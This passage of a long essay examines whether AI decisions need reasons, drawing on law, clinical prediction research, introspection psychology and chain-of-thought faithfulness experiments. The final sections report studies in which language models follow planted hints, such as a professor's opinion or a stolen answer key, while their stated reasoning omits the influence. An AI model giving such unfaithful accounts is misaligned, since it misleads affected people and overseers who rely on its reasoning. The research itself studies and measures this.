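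Zerilli and colleagues conclude that explanations of AI decisions should also cite something like beliefs, aims and evidence, the level Dennett called the intentional stance. Günther and Kasirzadeh reply that AI differs from people in ways that justify asking more of it, as does Hill.

Holding AI and people to the same standard is a stricter demand than it may sound. If a probation officer had called Eric Loomis a high risk and refused to say why, his lawyer would have objected. Under the same standard, the company that sold COMPAS would presumably have had to say which facts about Loomis raised his score, though it could have kept its formula secret.

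### Reasons that would be valid from an official

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) present a legal version of the view in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of research on designing AI systems to follow legal rules and methods. They suggest requiring AI systems to give "legally valid justifications" for their decisions, as people expect from human decision-makers. The law, they point out, often demands reasons from officials, trustees and others whom the public can't watch at work. They think the same requirement could also help with advanced AI, whose actions may become too numerous or complicated for anyone to supervise directly.

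For example, suppose a benefit is closed to anyone with more than £16,000 in savings. A person or an AI could validly refuse a claimant because she has £17,200 in two accounts. Neither could validly refuse her because most claimants from her postcode turn out to be ineligible, even if that is true and is what a neural network has learned. An accurate account of how the network works would explain a refusal made on that basis but would not justify it.

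The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues in *Explanation and justification* for "justifiable AI", whose decisions people can defend under their society's rules and norms. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that an algorithm should help people understand why its decision is correct. They think this would improve fairness, trust and people's ability to contest decisions more than transparency would.

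If AI has to meet the same standard as people, it should also get the same exemptions. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-giving without reasoners* (2025) gives the example of a driver filmed running a red light. A short computer-generated description of what happened is enough, and a police officer who wrote the ticket would hardly need to say more.

### Checking a reason without knowing its author

This approach works only if people can judge a reason without knowing what produced it. Mathematicians can do this with Lean, which checks a proof the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote it. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues, 2026) describes a more modest check for medical rules.

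Their software applies rules to find genetic variants (differences in a person's DNA) that might cause disease. In one demonstration, a rule with 21 steps picked out 55 variants from about 5.6 million. One step rejects any variant with a frequency of at least 1% in a large population database, because a variant that common is unlikely to cause a rare disease. The software shows which step decided each case. For instance, it selected one variant because a second variant affected the other copy of the same gene.

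Each step also carries labels for the kind of evidence it uses. The software rejects a rule that is labelled as using evidence about a single variant but relies on evidence about a whole gene, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. But Bouzinier and colleagues have demonstrated this only on reference data, not in a working clinic. A rule that passes the check can still be wrong, because the 1% threshold might be too high or too low.

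Someone must also establish the facts. A claimant's savings appear on her bank statement, but no document can show a parole board whether a prisoner is sorry. If the board's reason is that he showed no remorse, a reader who wasn't at the hearing has to trust whoever formed that impression.

### Nine models under questioning

People who agree on the facts may still disagree about values. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) tested whether language models can defend their decisions in such cases. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly preferable answer. After a model gave its verdict and reasons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the type of argument and asked the critical questions that argumentation theorists associate with that type. For example, a model that recommended breaking a promise to prevent some harm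 might be asked whether the harm could be prevented another way.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then scored each defence on whether its claims were reasonable, relevant and enough to support the verdict. A defence failed if it got the lowest mark on any of the three. The two models agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6% of cases, and people decided the rest.

About 18% of the scores were failures. The failure rate was 1% for GPT-5.4 but 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 51% for Llama 3.3. The models almost never said anything irrelevant, and they contradicted themselves or abandoned their argument in only about 2% of cases. More often, a failing model hedged so much that its answers no longer adequately supported its verdict.

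Hedging is sometimes appropriate, though. An official who narrows her position after hearing a claimant's objection may be using the hearing as intended. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge this and want tests in which an affected person can accept or reject a concession. They didn't put the questions to any people, so their results can't show whether the models argue as well as a human official would.

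The researchers could read the earlier reasoning of eight models, though for two of them they had only a summary. On at least a fifth of the dilemmas, each model defended its verdict with a different type of argument from the one in its earlier reasoning. If only an argument's soundness matters, this is no more troubling than a judge tidying up her thoughts before publishing an opinion.

### Why people ask less of other people

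Few people complain about how much human reasons leave out. They may overestimate how well they understand human decision-makers, as Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner suggest in *The Human Black-Box*. They ran three experiments with about 400 online participants each. Some participants read about a judge assessing whether a prisoner would reoffend, a recruiter assessing video interviews, or a radiologist looking for joint disease on a scan. Others read about an algorithm doing the same job. All participants rated how well they understood the decision-maker's process from 1 to 7, but half had to explain it in detail first.

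| Task | Person, no explanation first | Algorithm, no explanation first | Person, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing prisoners | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Assessing interviews | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Reading scans | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

Participants who tried to explain how a judge assesses prisoners rated their understanding about two points lower than those who hadn't tried. When an algorithm made the assessment, the difference was about one point.

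Bonezzi and colleagues think people imagine how they would make a decision themselves, then assume that a judge does something similar. To test this, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to assess a prisoner's risk, and told others that ordinary people find it very difficult. Participants rated how well they understood a judge's or an algorithm's assessment before and after trying to explain it. For the judge, ratings fell by 1.38 points among those who had heard the task was easy and by 0.48 among those who had heard it was difficult. For the algorithm, they fell by 0.72 and 0.91, too close to count as a real difference. In another experiment, ratings for a radiologist fell by 1.06 points, but by only 0.36 when participants had first described how they differed from a radiologist.

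These results support the claim that people overestimate one another's transparency, but they are weaker evidence that people are wrong to demand less from a judge than from an algorithm. Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable*, points out that becoming a judge takes years of competition, which is another reason to trust judges without an explanation. People can also become more suspicious when they imagine themselves in the decision-maker's place. Someone who would be tempted to favour applicants of her own background may expect a recruiter to do the same.

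### Two juries, four kinds of decision

How much explanation people want from AI also depends on what it decides, as van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) found in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*. In February 2019 they held two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry, each with 18 members chosen to resemble the population of England. The jurors spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing the question. They compared three imaginary systems. System A was less accurate than a human expert but explained its decisions fully. System B was as accurate as an expert and gave partial explanations. System C was more accurate than an expert and gave none. The table shows how many jurors chose each.

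| Decision | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Screening job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors who chose System C for medicine said it would save lives and waste fewer kidneys. One group compared a transplant patient to a lottery winner, who doesn't need to know what order the balls came up in. Jurors who wanted explanations argued that people could learn from them and improve their prospects, and that explanations would help humans notice bias.

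These votes partly match what the law already requires of people. Judges have to explain prison sentences, but consent law doesn't require doctors to explain their reasoning. The match is weaker in recruitment, where 24 of the 36 jurors thought it was very or fairly important for a job applicant to receive an explanation of an automated decision. Bonezzi and colleagues note that human recruiters have no duty to explain how they decide, so holding recruiters and machines to the same standard might mean requiring more of recruiters. But the jurors voted only on machines, so it isn't clear what they would have asked of a person.

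Van der Veer and colleagues chose the accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice rather than to match real systems. Rudin's examples show that a model people can follow is sometimes as accurate as an opaque one. None of the three systems resembled a modern language model, which can write a fluent explanation of almost any decision.

### Good reasons for either answer

That fluency creates the main difficulty for the same standard. Imagine a prisoner who has completed every course his prison offers and has a job waiting, but who hit another prisoner eleven months ago. A language model could write either of these:

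> Release refused. He assaulted another prisoner within the past year, which suggests that he still responds to provocation with violence.

> Release is granted. He has completed every course available to him, has a job to go to and has behaved well since a single fight eleven months ago.

Both letters cite true and relevant facts, and either might survive an appeal. If the model can write both equally well, the prisoner learns little from his letter about why he received that one and not the other.

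A member of the parole board could write both letters too, but what people know about other people helps them to doubt her. They know that officials fear headlines and dislike insolence, and that some are lazy. They can easily guess that the dishevelled loan applicant made a bad impression. They know much less about what might sway a language model, such as the order of the documents or a spelling mistake. The experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues weaken this objection, because they suggest that people overestimate how well they understand one another. But someone who can't explain how judges assess risk may still know which influences to suspect.

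Another difference, according to Peters, is that people tend to live up to the reasons they give. If a recruiter says she rejected someone for lack of experience and then hires someone with less, others will criticise her for inconsistency. This gives her a motive to make experience count in future, even if she only thought of that reason after rejecting the candidate. Peters cites an experiment in which researchers misled people about their own answers, so that some defended a political view they had originally rejected. The change of opinion often lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons.

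A post hoc method such as LIME has no such effect, because it describes a network without changing it. If LIME wrongly indicates that a network assessed a prisoner by his age when it used his ethnicity, the network will keep using ethnicity until a programmer fixes it.

Peters wrote in 2022 about explanations from a separate program, but a language model can take its own earlier reasons as input. Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares such models to judges, who extend the patterns in past cases to new ones and give reasons that later judges can use. A parole board could give the model its own earlier decisions and reject any new decision that departed from them without explanation. Unless the board set this up, the model would usually decide each prisoner's case without access to what it had written about previous ones.

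Supporters of the same standard can also reply that lawyers have always found good arguments for whichever side pays them. Courts deal with this by letting another lawyer argue the opposite case, and a judge decides between them without investigating what either privately believes. The loser can often appeal. A prisoner could likewise challenge the model's reasons, perhaps with help from another model.

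This is a good reply if the model's job is to argue for one side. But a parole board is supposed to weigh both sides before it decides, and people trust its reasons more than a lawyer's because they assume it did. If a model can justify either result on request, people have less reason to assume it weighed both sides. Appeals also depend on people bringing them, so an office that sends out thousands of well-written refusals may never hear about its mistakes if the recipients find the letters convincing.

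An appeal can show that a reason is false or unlawful, but in a close case like this prisoner's, both letters would pass. To find out whether the model was treating prisoners unfairly, someone would have to compare its decisions about many prisoners with similar records, which they could do even if the model gave no reasons.

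## The view that tested accuracy can stand in for reasons

People can also judge a system by its results rather than its reasons. The philosopher Alex John London thinks doctors should be willing to do this when nobody understands a disease well enough for the reasons to be worth much.

London borrows a contrast from Aristotle between a man who knows from experience that chicken is good for his patients but can't say why, and a man who knows that lean meat is healthy but not that chicken is lean. Aristotle expected the first man to cure more people. Structural engineers have both kinds of knowledge. They can explain why a bridge will stand and are usually right, so London's argument doesn't apply to them. He thinks medicine is still mostly in the first man's position, knowing that a treatment works but not why, as it was with aspirin for 72 years.

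Medical explanations have often been persuasive and wrong. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast, the chest muscles under it and the nearby lymph nodes, on the theory that taking more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Trials that began in the 1970s found that women lived just as long after smaller operations. Later, doctors gave women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy, then a transplant of their own bone marrow to replace what the drugs had destroyed. The theory behind this treatment also failed in trials. Researchers also expected beta-carotene and vitamin A to protect smokers from lung cancer, but they stopped an American trial early because people taking the supplements were developing 28% more lung cancers than those on a placebo.

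London concludes that a plausible explanation of why a treatment or diagnosis is right should count for less than careful testing. He adds that doctors often adapt treatments to individual patients using associations they couldn't write down and nobody has checked, while a computer's accuracy is at least easy to measure.

His examples are strong evidence against trusting theories of disease. But someone who asks how a program reached its answer may be asking for less than a theory of disease. A radiologist needs no theory of cancer to ask whether a network used the mass or the text printed beside it. Yoon and colleagues, replying to London, retell a well-known story about a program that separated pictures of huskies from pictures of wolves perfectly, until researchers discovered that it was detecting snow in the background. Testing it on more pictures of the same kind would not have revealed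 the problem, because it would have kept scoring well.

London wants tests that would catch this. He would try each system on several sets of data and compare it with normal care in a trial. He would then approve it only for the task it had passed, as regulators do with drugs, and keep checking it afterwards. He thinks the pneumonia model's mistake about asthmatics would have come from using it for a decision that nobody had tested. A picture of a wolf on grass would have exposed the husky program's flaw, but somebody would have had to think to include one.

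### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

A person who reads the time from a good watch is justified in believing it, even if she doesn't know how watches work. Philosophers called reliabilists generalise from cases like this. They hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply this idea to an imaginary program called dose-AI, which calculates doses of chemotherapy. A doctor can justifiably believe that a dose is correct if dose-AI is reliable, though she can't follow the calculation. But she needs evidence that it is reliable. Developers can compare its answers with known solutions and experimental results, and check that its results don't depend on an arbitrary simplification in the model. The record of earlier systems and the judgement of experts also count as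 evidence.

They doubt that a second program can supply this evidence by explaining the first. It might produce a coloured map of the parts of an image that supposedly mattered, but the doctor can't follow how it made the map, and the map might leave out something important. She would then have to worry about both programs. This is a good argument against post hoc explanations, but it has little force against an interpretable model such as Rudin's three rules for predicting arrests, which need no second program to explain them.

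A system's reliability also depends on where people use it. The reliability of Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments, differed between the New York cancer centre that helped to train it and a hospital in Copenhagen. A doctor elsewhere would have to decide which of the two her own hospital resembled.

A doctor who is justified in believing a program's result still has to decide what to do. Suppose the program correctly warns that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor might give antibiotics at once, while another might wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both would say they were putting safety first. Durán and Jongsma conclude that doctors must still discuss the options with the patient or family, and can do so without being able to explain the algorithm.

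In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues warn more sharply about post hoc explanations. Changing a few pixels in a scan can produce a very different explanation of almost the same image. A doctor who sees only one of these explanations may think she understands the network when she doesn't, which they call "ersatz understanding", and may then trust it more than she should.

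They would prefer regulators to ask how well a device works when its intended users operate it, and to require clinical trials for at least some of the riskier devices. They compare AI to prescription drugs, which many doctors trust because the FDA approved them, without knowing much about the trials. The comparison makes AI devices seem better tested than they were. Most of those on the American market in 2021 had gone on sale without a clinical trial, because their makers had only to show that they were substantially equivalent to something already on sale.

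Babic and colleagues make an exception for rationing. They would choose an interpretable model, even if it were somewhat less accurate, to decide which patients get dialysis when a hospital has too few machines. A patient who doesn't get a machine has a complaint about fairness, which high average accuracy doesn't resolve.

### Twenty-one facts about a prisoner

Researchers were testing experts against simple formulas long before neural networks could read scans. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men released on parole in Illinois. He took 21 facts about each man, such as his age, his crime and his earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions, which were slightly better than the count at identifying who would succeed on parole and much worse at identifying who would fail. The psychiatrists also left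 many cases undecided.

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes this study and several like it. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted students' grades after interviewing them and reading their test results, hobbies and family details. An equation that used only an aptitude test and school grades did about as well for women and better for men. In another study, psychiatrists and a 30-item scale predicted which of five outcomes patients with schizophrenia would have after electroshock therapy. The scale was right for about 81% of the 343 patients and the psychiatrists for about 45%.

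The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 such comparisons in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He scored one in the experts' favour, but its statistics turned out to be faulty, so the experts did not clearly beat the formula in any of them. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) analysed 136 studies, covering medicine, psychology, parole, job performance and bankruptcy. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 of them, the experts in 8, and the other 64 were roughly level. "Clearly" meant a gap about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. The experts usually had more information than the formula, and experience made little difference to their accuracy.

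The gap isn't always so large. Across 41 studies of doctors' forecasts about their patients, the typical statistical model ranked 73% of pairs of patients correctly and the typical doctor 71%. Most of those studies had serious weaknesses.

Most of the famous formulas in this research, which supporters of opaque AI sometimes cite, were easy to read. A prisoner in Illinois could have counted the facts in his own favour. Among the 136 studies, the best results came from weighted sums, which work much like a lender's scorecard. The research is good evidence that people should test experts' judgement instead of assuming it is sound, but it doesn't show that accurate rules have to be unreadable.

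It does support London's argument in another way. One item on the electroshock scale was whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character, a distinction from Freud that few psychiatrists would defend today. The scale predicted well with this item included. A reader could follow every step of the calculation and still have no good explanation of why the scale worked.

Many clinicians objected to formulas, as they did to clinical trials, for treating every case as a statistic, as Recht (2025) puts it in *The Actuary's Final Word*. Grove and Meehl reply with a story about a dictator who forces a prisoner to play Russian roulette but lets him choose between two six-chamber revolvers, one holding one bullet and the other five. The prisoner will play only once, but he would be foolish to ignore the odds.

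Meehl accepted that an expert should sometimes overrule a formula. He imagined an equation that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the professor has broken his leg should ignore that prediction. Meehl thought such clear exceptions were rare and that clinicians identified too many. To recognise one, a clinician must know what information the formula already includes. She can see that an equation using test scores and school grades doesn't include a broken leg, but she may not be able to tell whether a network that uses a patient's entire medical record has already accounted for it.

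### Reasons that outsiders can follow

London worries, as do Babic and colleagues, that explanations mislead the people who receive them. Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance* (2021), argues that having to give explanations can also make experts worse at their work. He starts from a warning the philosopher Onora O'Neill gave in her 2002 BBC lectures, that people who expect the public to read their words may hide what they think. For example, a head teacher might write a bland reference.

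Nguyen thinks the damage goes beyond dishonesty. Experts have reasons that only people with similar training can assess. If outsiders are checking on them, experts are safest doing only what outsiders would find reasonable, and they can do this sincerely. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, a podcast interview from the Prindle Institute, he says transparency confines experts to the kinds of reasons that non-experts can understand.

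Suppose hospital managers make a radiologist justify every decision to call a patient back for more tests. She can easily defend calling back a woman with a spiculated mass, but not one whose mammogram just looks wrong, although radiologists can sometimes detect a cancer that way before there is anything to point to. After struggling to justify a few such callbacks, she may stop acting on these impressions, and she would then find fewer cancers even though her reports would all be true.

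Nguyen wants to keep oversight, because experts can be corrupt or biased and transparency helps expose them. He thinks people have to accept a painful compromise between using expertise fully and guarding against its abuse.

His argument seems to favour judging the radiologist by her results, but outsiders can also follow a published success rate, and it too can distort her work. A surgeon whose death rate appears in a newspaper can improve it by turning away the sickest patients. A software company could likewise raise its product's success rate by testing it on easy cases.

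### A thousand patients, then a different thousand

Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients a year with bowel symptoms, 100 of whom have cancer (the figures are invented). It can give 180 of the 1,000 a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Using past patients whose diagnoses it knows, the hospital tests two ways of choosing the 180. One is a readable rule that adds up points for age, anaemia and bleeding, and the other is an opaque neural network that uses the whole medical record. The network finds ten more cancers than the rule, so the hospital adopts it.

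Then a hospital in the next town closes, and half the patients now come from there. They have cancer just as often, but their doctors kept records differently, so the network finds only half of their cancers. The rule works as well as before, because anaemia is as good a sign of cancer in one town as in the other.

| 1,000 patients, 100 with cancer | Found by network | Missed by network | Found by rule | Missed by rule |
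|---|---|---|---|---|
| In testing | 90 | 10 | 80 | 20 |
| After the change | 70 | 30 | 80 | 20 |

The staff can't see the bottom row of this table, but they quickly learn how many colonoscopies find cancer. After six months, about 35 out of 90 have found it, when the staff expected 45. Chance would rarely produce such a large shortfall, but cancer might be less common among the new patients. The staff can't rule that out, because nobody has examined the people the network sent home.

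Suppose each missed cancer comes to light a year after the patient's visit, and the hospital usually hears of two or three every three months. For the first year after the change it hears of no more than usual, because the cancers reported that year were missed before the change. In the next three months it hears of seven or eight, and somebody investigates. By then the hospital has seen 1,250 patients since the change, and the network has missed about 37 of their cancers. The rule would have missed 25, so about 12 people have had a late diagnosis that the rule would have prevented.

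The hospital could look for missed cancers by giving colonoscopies to a random quarter of the patients whom the network sends home. This would add 205 examinations a year to the 180 it already does. The extra examinations would find seven or eight cancers a year instead of two or three, but the hospital would need most of a year to be confident of the difference.

If the staff realise that the new patients may be different, they can test the network much more easily on the closed hospital's old records and learn within days that it misses half the cancers. But they may not notice a change less obvious than a hospital closing, such as a laboratory reporting a blood test differently, which could make the network just as inaccurate.

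Grove and Meehl thought monitoring a formula was easy, since a clerk could count the hits and misses over a few hundred cases. That works if they become known soon. This hospital sees 250 patients every three months, but then waits a year to learn which ones it wrongly sent home.

The hospital may have been right to choose the network. The network finds ten more cancers a year than the rule until conditions change, then ten fewer a year until someone fixes it. If such a change happens every five years and takes 15 months to discover and correct, the network finds about 25 more cancers than the rule over the five years. If it happens every two years, the network finds about five fewer over the two years.

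The rule could also have failed. If the new patients had been much younger, a rule that gives points for age might have missed many of them, though the staff could have guessed this by reading the rule. Doctors' judgement has the same weakness. Grove and Meehl point out that clinicians, too, learned from other patients in other places, and hardly anyone counts their misses.

### When nobody can mark the answers

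The bowel clinic is well suited to validation because it eventually learns who had cancer, its mix of patients changes only occasionally, and everyone agrees that the aim is to find cancer.

Even in medicine, people can disagree about what counts as success. A doctor who orders a colonoscopy for everyone misses no cancers. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (2015) attributes differences between rules and doctors largely to how readily each gives a positive diagnosis. Whether the rule or the doctor is better then depends on how much harm a missed disease does compared with a false alarm, which accuracy figures don't measure.

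Testers can also measure the wrong thing. Yoon and colleagues mention an algorithm, used on millions of Americans a year, that was biased against Black patients. It helped choose who got extra medical care by predicting how much each patient would cost. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so they looked healthier than they were. Anyone who checked the predictions against costs would have been satisfied. Yoon and colleagues think the bias would have been easier to find if researchers could have seen how the algorithm worked, but researchers discovered it with a better test, which compared the predictions with patients' health.

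Criminal sentences are much harder to validate. A court can find out whether people it released were arrested again, but not whether someone in prison would have committed a crime if released. Judges also base sentences partly on what the offender deserves, and nothing that happens later can show that six years was right and five was wrong.

Asylum decisions are hard to test for accuracy. An official who refuses a claim seldom learns what happened to the person sent home, and one who grants a claim may never learn whether it was true. A coup can suddenly make years of experience with a country useless. A government could test software against appeal judges' rulings, but that would measure agreement with the judges, as MYCIN's test measured agreement with specialists. People also disagree about how many false claims a country should accept to avoid sending one person back to be tortured.

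For a new scientific claim, there may be no earlier cases similar enough to test an AI system on. If a system announces the cause of a disease, its success with easier questions is some evidence that it is right, but this question may be too hard for it. Scientists can check the claim by experiment, but that might take years. Until then, they have to judge it largely by the data and reasoning that come with it.

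## Whether stated reasons reveal what produced a decision

When nobody can test a conclusion, people have to judge it by the reasons given for it. For those who would hold AI to the same standard as people, it is mostly enough that those reasons are sound. But someone who wants to know whether prejudice influenced a decision, or how the same official will decide the next case, needs reasons that are also faithful, meaning that they describe what actually produced the decision. Psychologists have doubted for about fifty years that people can reliably give faithful reasons, and computer scientists now run experiments similar to theirs on language models.

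### Identical stockings and swapped photographs

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments in which people later failed to mention something that had clearly influenced them. In one, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by about four to one, according to PsyBlog's *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*. No shopper gave the position as a reason, and when the researchers asked, nearly all denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. They argued that people explain a choice by naming a plausible cause, as an onlooker might.

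The shoppers may have been doing different things when they explained their choices, though. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on false explanations that people give sincerely, imagines three shoppers who each say they picked the brightest pair. The pair's position may really have made it look brighter to one, so she is wrong about the stockings but right about why she chose them. Another has no idea what influenced him. The third thinks the researcher wants her to justify her choice, so she looks for something good about the stockings. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also argues that the study doesn't discredit introspection, because its interpreters have misunderstood what introspection is supposed to reveal.

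Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) designed an experiment in which some explanations were certain to be wrong. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even when the count included those who claimed afterwards to have suspected something. One participant said he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wore none.

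People's explanations after a swap were about as detailed and confident as those they gave when there was no swap, so a listener couldn't have told them apart. But the experiment doesn't show that ordinary explanations are usually wrong, since the researchers used a conjuring trick to make these fail, and choosing between two strangers' faces matters little.

### What people can report

Other psychologists replied that the accuracy of people's reports depends on the kind of thinking. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can accurately report the steps they take to solve a problem if they speak while they work. A man multiplying 17 by 6 might say that ten sixes are 60, seven sixes are 42, and the total is 102. He can put each step into words because it passes through his attention, but he could not say how he recognised the digits.

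People can also report fairly accurately what mattered to them in some everyday choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between two homes to rent, each described by nine features such as its size and the traffic nearby. The researchers used the choices to calculate how much weight each person had given each feature, then compared this with the person's own account. The average correlation (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation) was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 in a study of films. About half the people choosing homes used a single feature, which is easy to report, but the averages for the rest were still 0.75 and 0.82. Their accounts of how they had combined the features matched their choices much less closely.

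The participants might have worked out how much weight they gave each factor by noticing what they kept choosing, and *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* says this is hard to rule out. Morris and colleagues therefore showed the choices to other people and paid them for accurate guesses about the weights. The participants were still more accurate, so they probably knew something about themselves that their choices alone didn't reveal.

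These results conflict with the stocking study less than they seem to. The people choosing homes read a list of nine features and later said how much each had mattered, whereas no shopper had thought of position as a feature of the stockings. A judge might correctly report that a man's criminal record counted for more than his age, without noticing that his tattoos also affected the decision.

### The hint test

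Researchers test language models in much the same way. They add an influence and check whether the model's chain of thought mentions it. Suppose a multiple-choice question describes a 68-year-old woman who has iron-deficiency anaemia and takes ibuprofen, and asks for the most likely cause. The model answers that her stomach is bleeding. The researchers then ask again, adding that a professor of medicine believes the answer is bowel cancer, and the model changes its answer to bowel cancer. It might write either of these first:

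> The professor thinks this is bowel cancer. The patient's age fits, so I will choose that.

> At 68, iron-deficiency anaemia is a warning sign of bowel cancer. Ibuprofen could also explain it, but a tumour is more likely.

The second explanation gives better medical reasoning, which a doctor could check. But it doesn't reveal that the model changed its answer after somebody mentioned a professor.

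In these experiments, faithfulness is the share of influenced answers in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint:

> Faithfulness rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint ÷ all influenced answers

For example, researchers might add a hint to 100 questions. The model keeps its original answer on 60 and switches to an answer the hint didn't suggest on 8, so the researchers set these 68 aside. On the other 32, the model switches to the hinted answer, and its chain of thought acknowledges the hint in 24. The faithfulness rate is 24 ÷ 32, or 75%. A model that followed only four hints and acknowledged three would also score 75%, though it would be much harder to mislead.

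Miles Turpin and colleagues used an early version of this test in 2023 on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which are now long out of date. In one experiment, they put worked examples before the question and ordered the options in each example so that the right answer was always A. The models chose A more often and justified it in their chains of thought without mentioning the pattern.

In 2025 Anthropic tested newer models that had learned to write long chains of thought. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so the length of an explanation did not show that it was complete.

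### Twelve models and five hints

Richard Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models were not consistently more faithful. He measured the rate in two ways. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain of thought depended on the hint, and separately, a program searched for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The table leaves out one hint, which only changed the order of the options.

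| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's hidden labels | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer from a stolen key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

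The two figures for the professor differ so much because a chain of thought can mention him without acknowledging his influence. A model might write that the professor prefers B, go through the medical evidence, and conclude that B is right on the evidence alone. The phrase search counts that as faithful, but Claude may not. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave overall rates of 68.3% and 98.9%.

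DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the scores differ because his hints were more explicit, Claude used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and DeepSeek may have updated the model. None of these percentages is therefore a fixed property of a model, but both studies found that DeepSeek-R1 often left out an influence that had changed its answer.

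A patient or borrower usually sees only the final answer, which is often less revealing than the chain of thought. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words connected with the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had followed it. The words appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B followed a hint in 819 cases and mentioned it in the chain of thought in 93% of them, but never in the answer.

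Some of the search words, such as "source" and "evaluation", are common and might appear in a long chain of thought for other reasons, but the gap is too large to dismiss. A lender that sent applicants only a model's final explanation could unknowingly withhold the more faithful of the model's two accounts.

### When a missing hint is only an omission

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test mistakes incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. Any short account of billions of calculations has to leave things out, as a house buyer does when she explains months of searching in a few sentences. They ran the test on three small models and got the usual result: at least 80% of the answers influenced by the hint counted as unfaithful. They then examined the same chains of thought in other ways.

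One method was to replace the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the text had been contributing to it. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of the experiments, and in up to 60% in one.

They also measured the hint's effect through the chain of thought separately from its direct effect on the answer. Suppose a model normally gives bowel cancer a probability of 10%. The researchers keep the original question, which doesn't include the professor's opinion, but replace the model's chain of thought with the one it wrote after seeing that opinion. The substituted text doesn't mention the professor. If the probability rises to 35%, the text must have caused the 25-point rise, because nothing else has changed. The professor hint had a measurable effect through the text in all three small models, on every set of questions.

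This is good evidence that the chain of thought helps produce the answer. It is less comforting for the patient, because the text can carry the professor's influence without revealing it.

Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. Among 16 attempts in which the professor's hint changed the answer, the chance that at least one chain of thought acknowledged it was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. Because this chance rose with more attempts, they infer that the models often leave the hint out for lack of space. But a model with an independent 13% chance of acknowledging the hint on each attempt would do so at least once in 16 attempts about 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶). A patient given one explanation from such a model would have only a 13% chance of being told about the hint. For hints hidden in labels or marked with black squares,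 extra attempts made little difference in the small models.

The automated judge in their study was also poor at recognising acknowledgements, although the test with three dots gave similar results when they kept only texts that contained none of the hint's words. Their work shows that a chain of thought can still be useful when it fails the hint test. The test is still useful too, since people who ask for reasons often want to know about one particular influence, such as race.

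### Calculations that need paper

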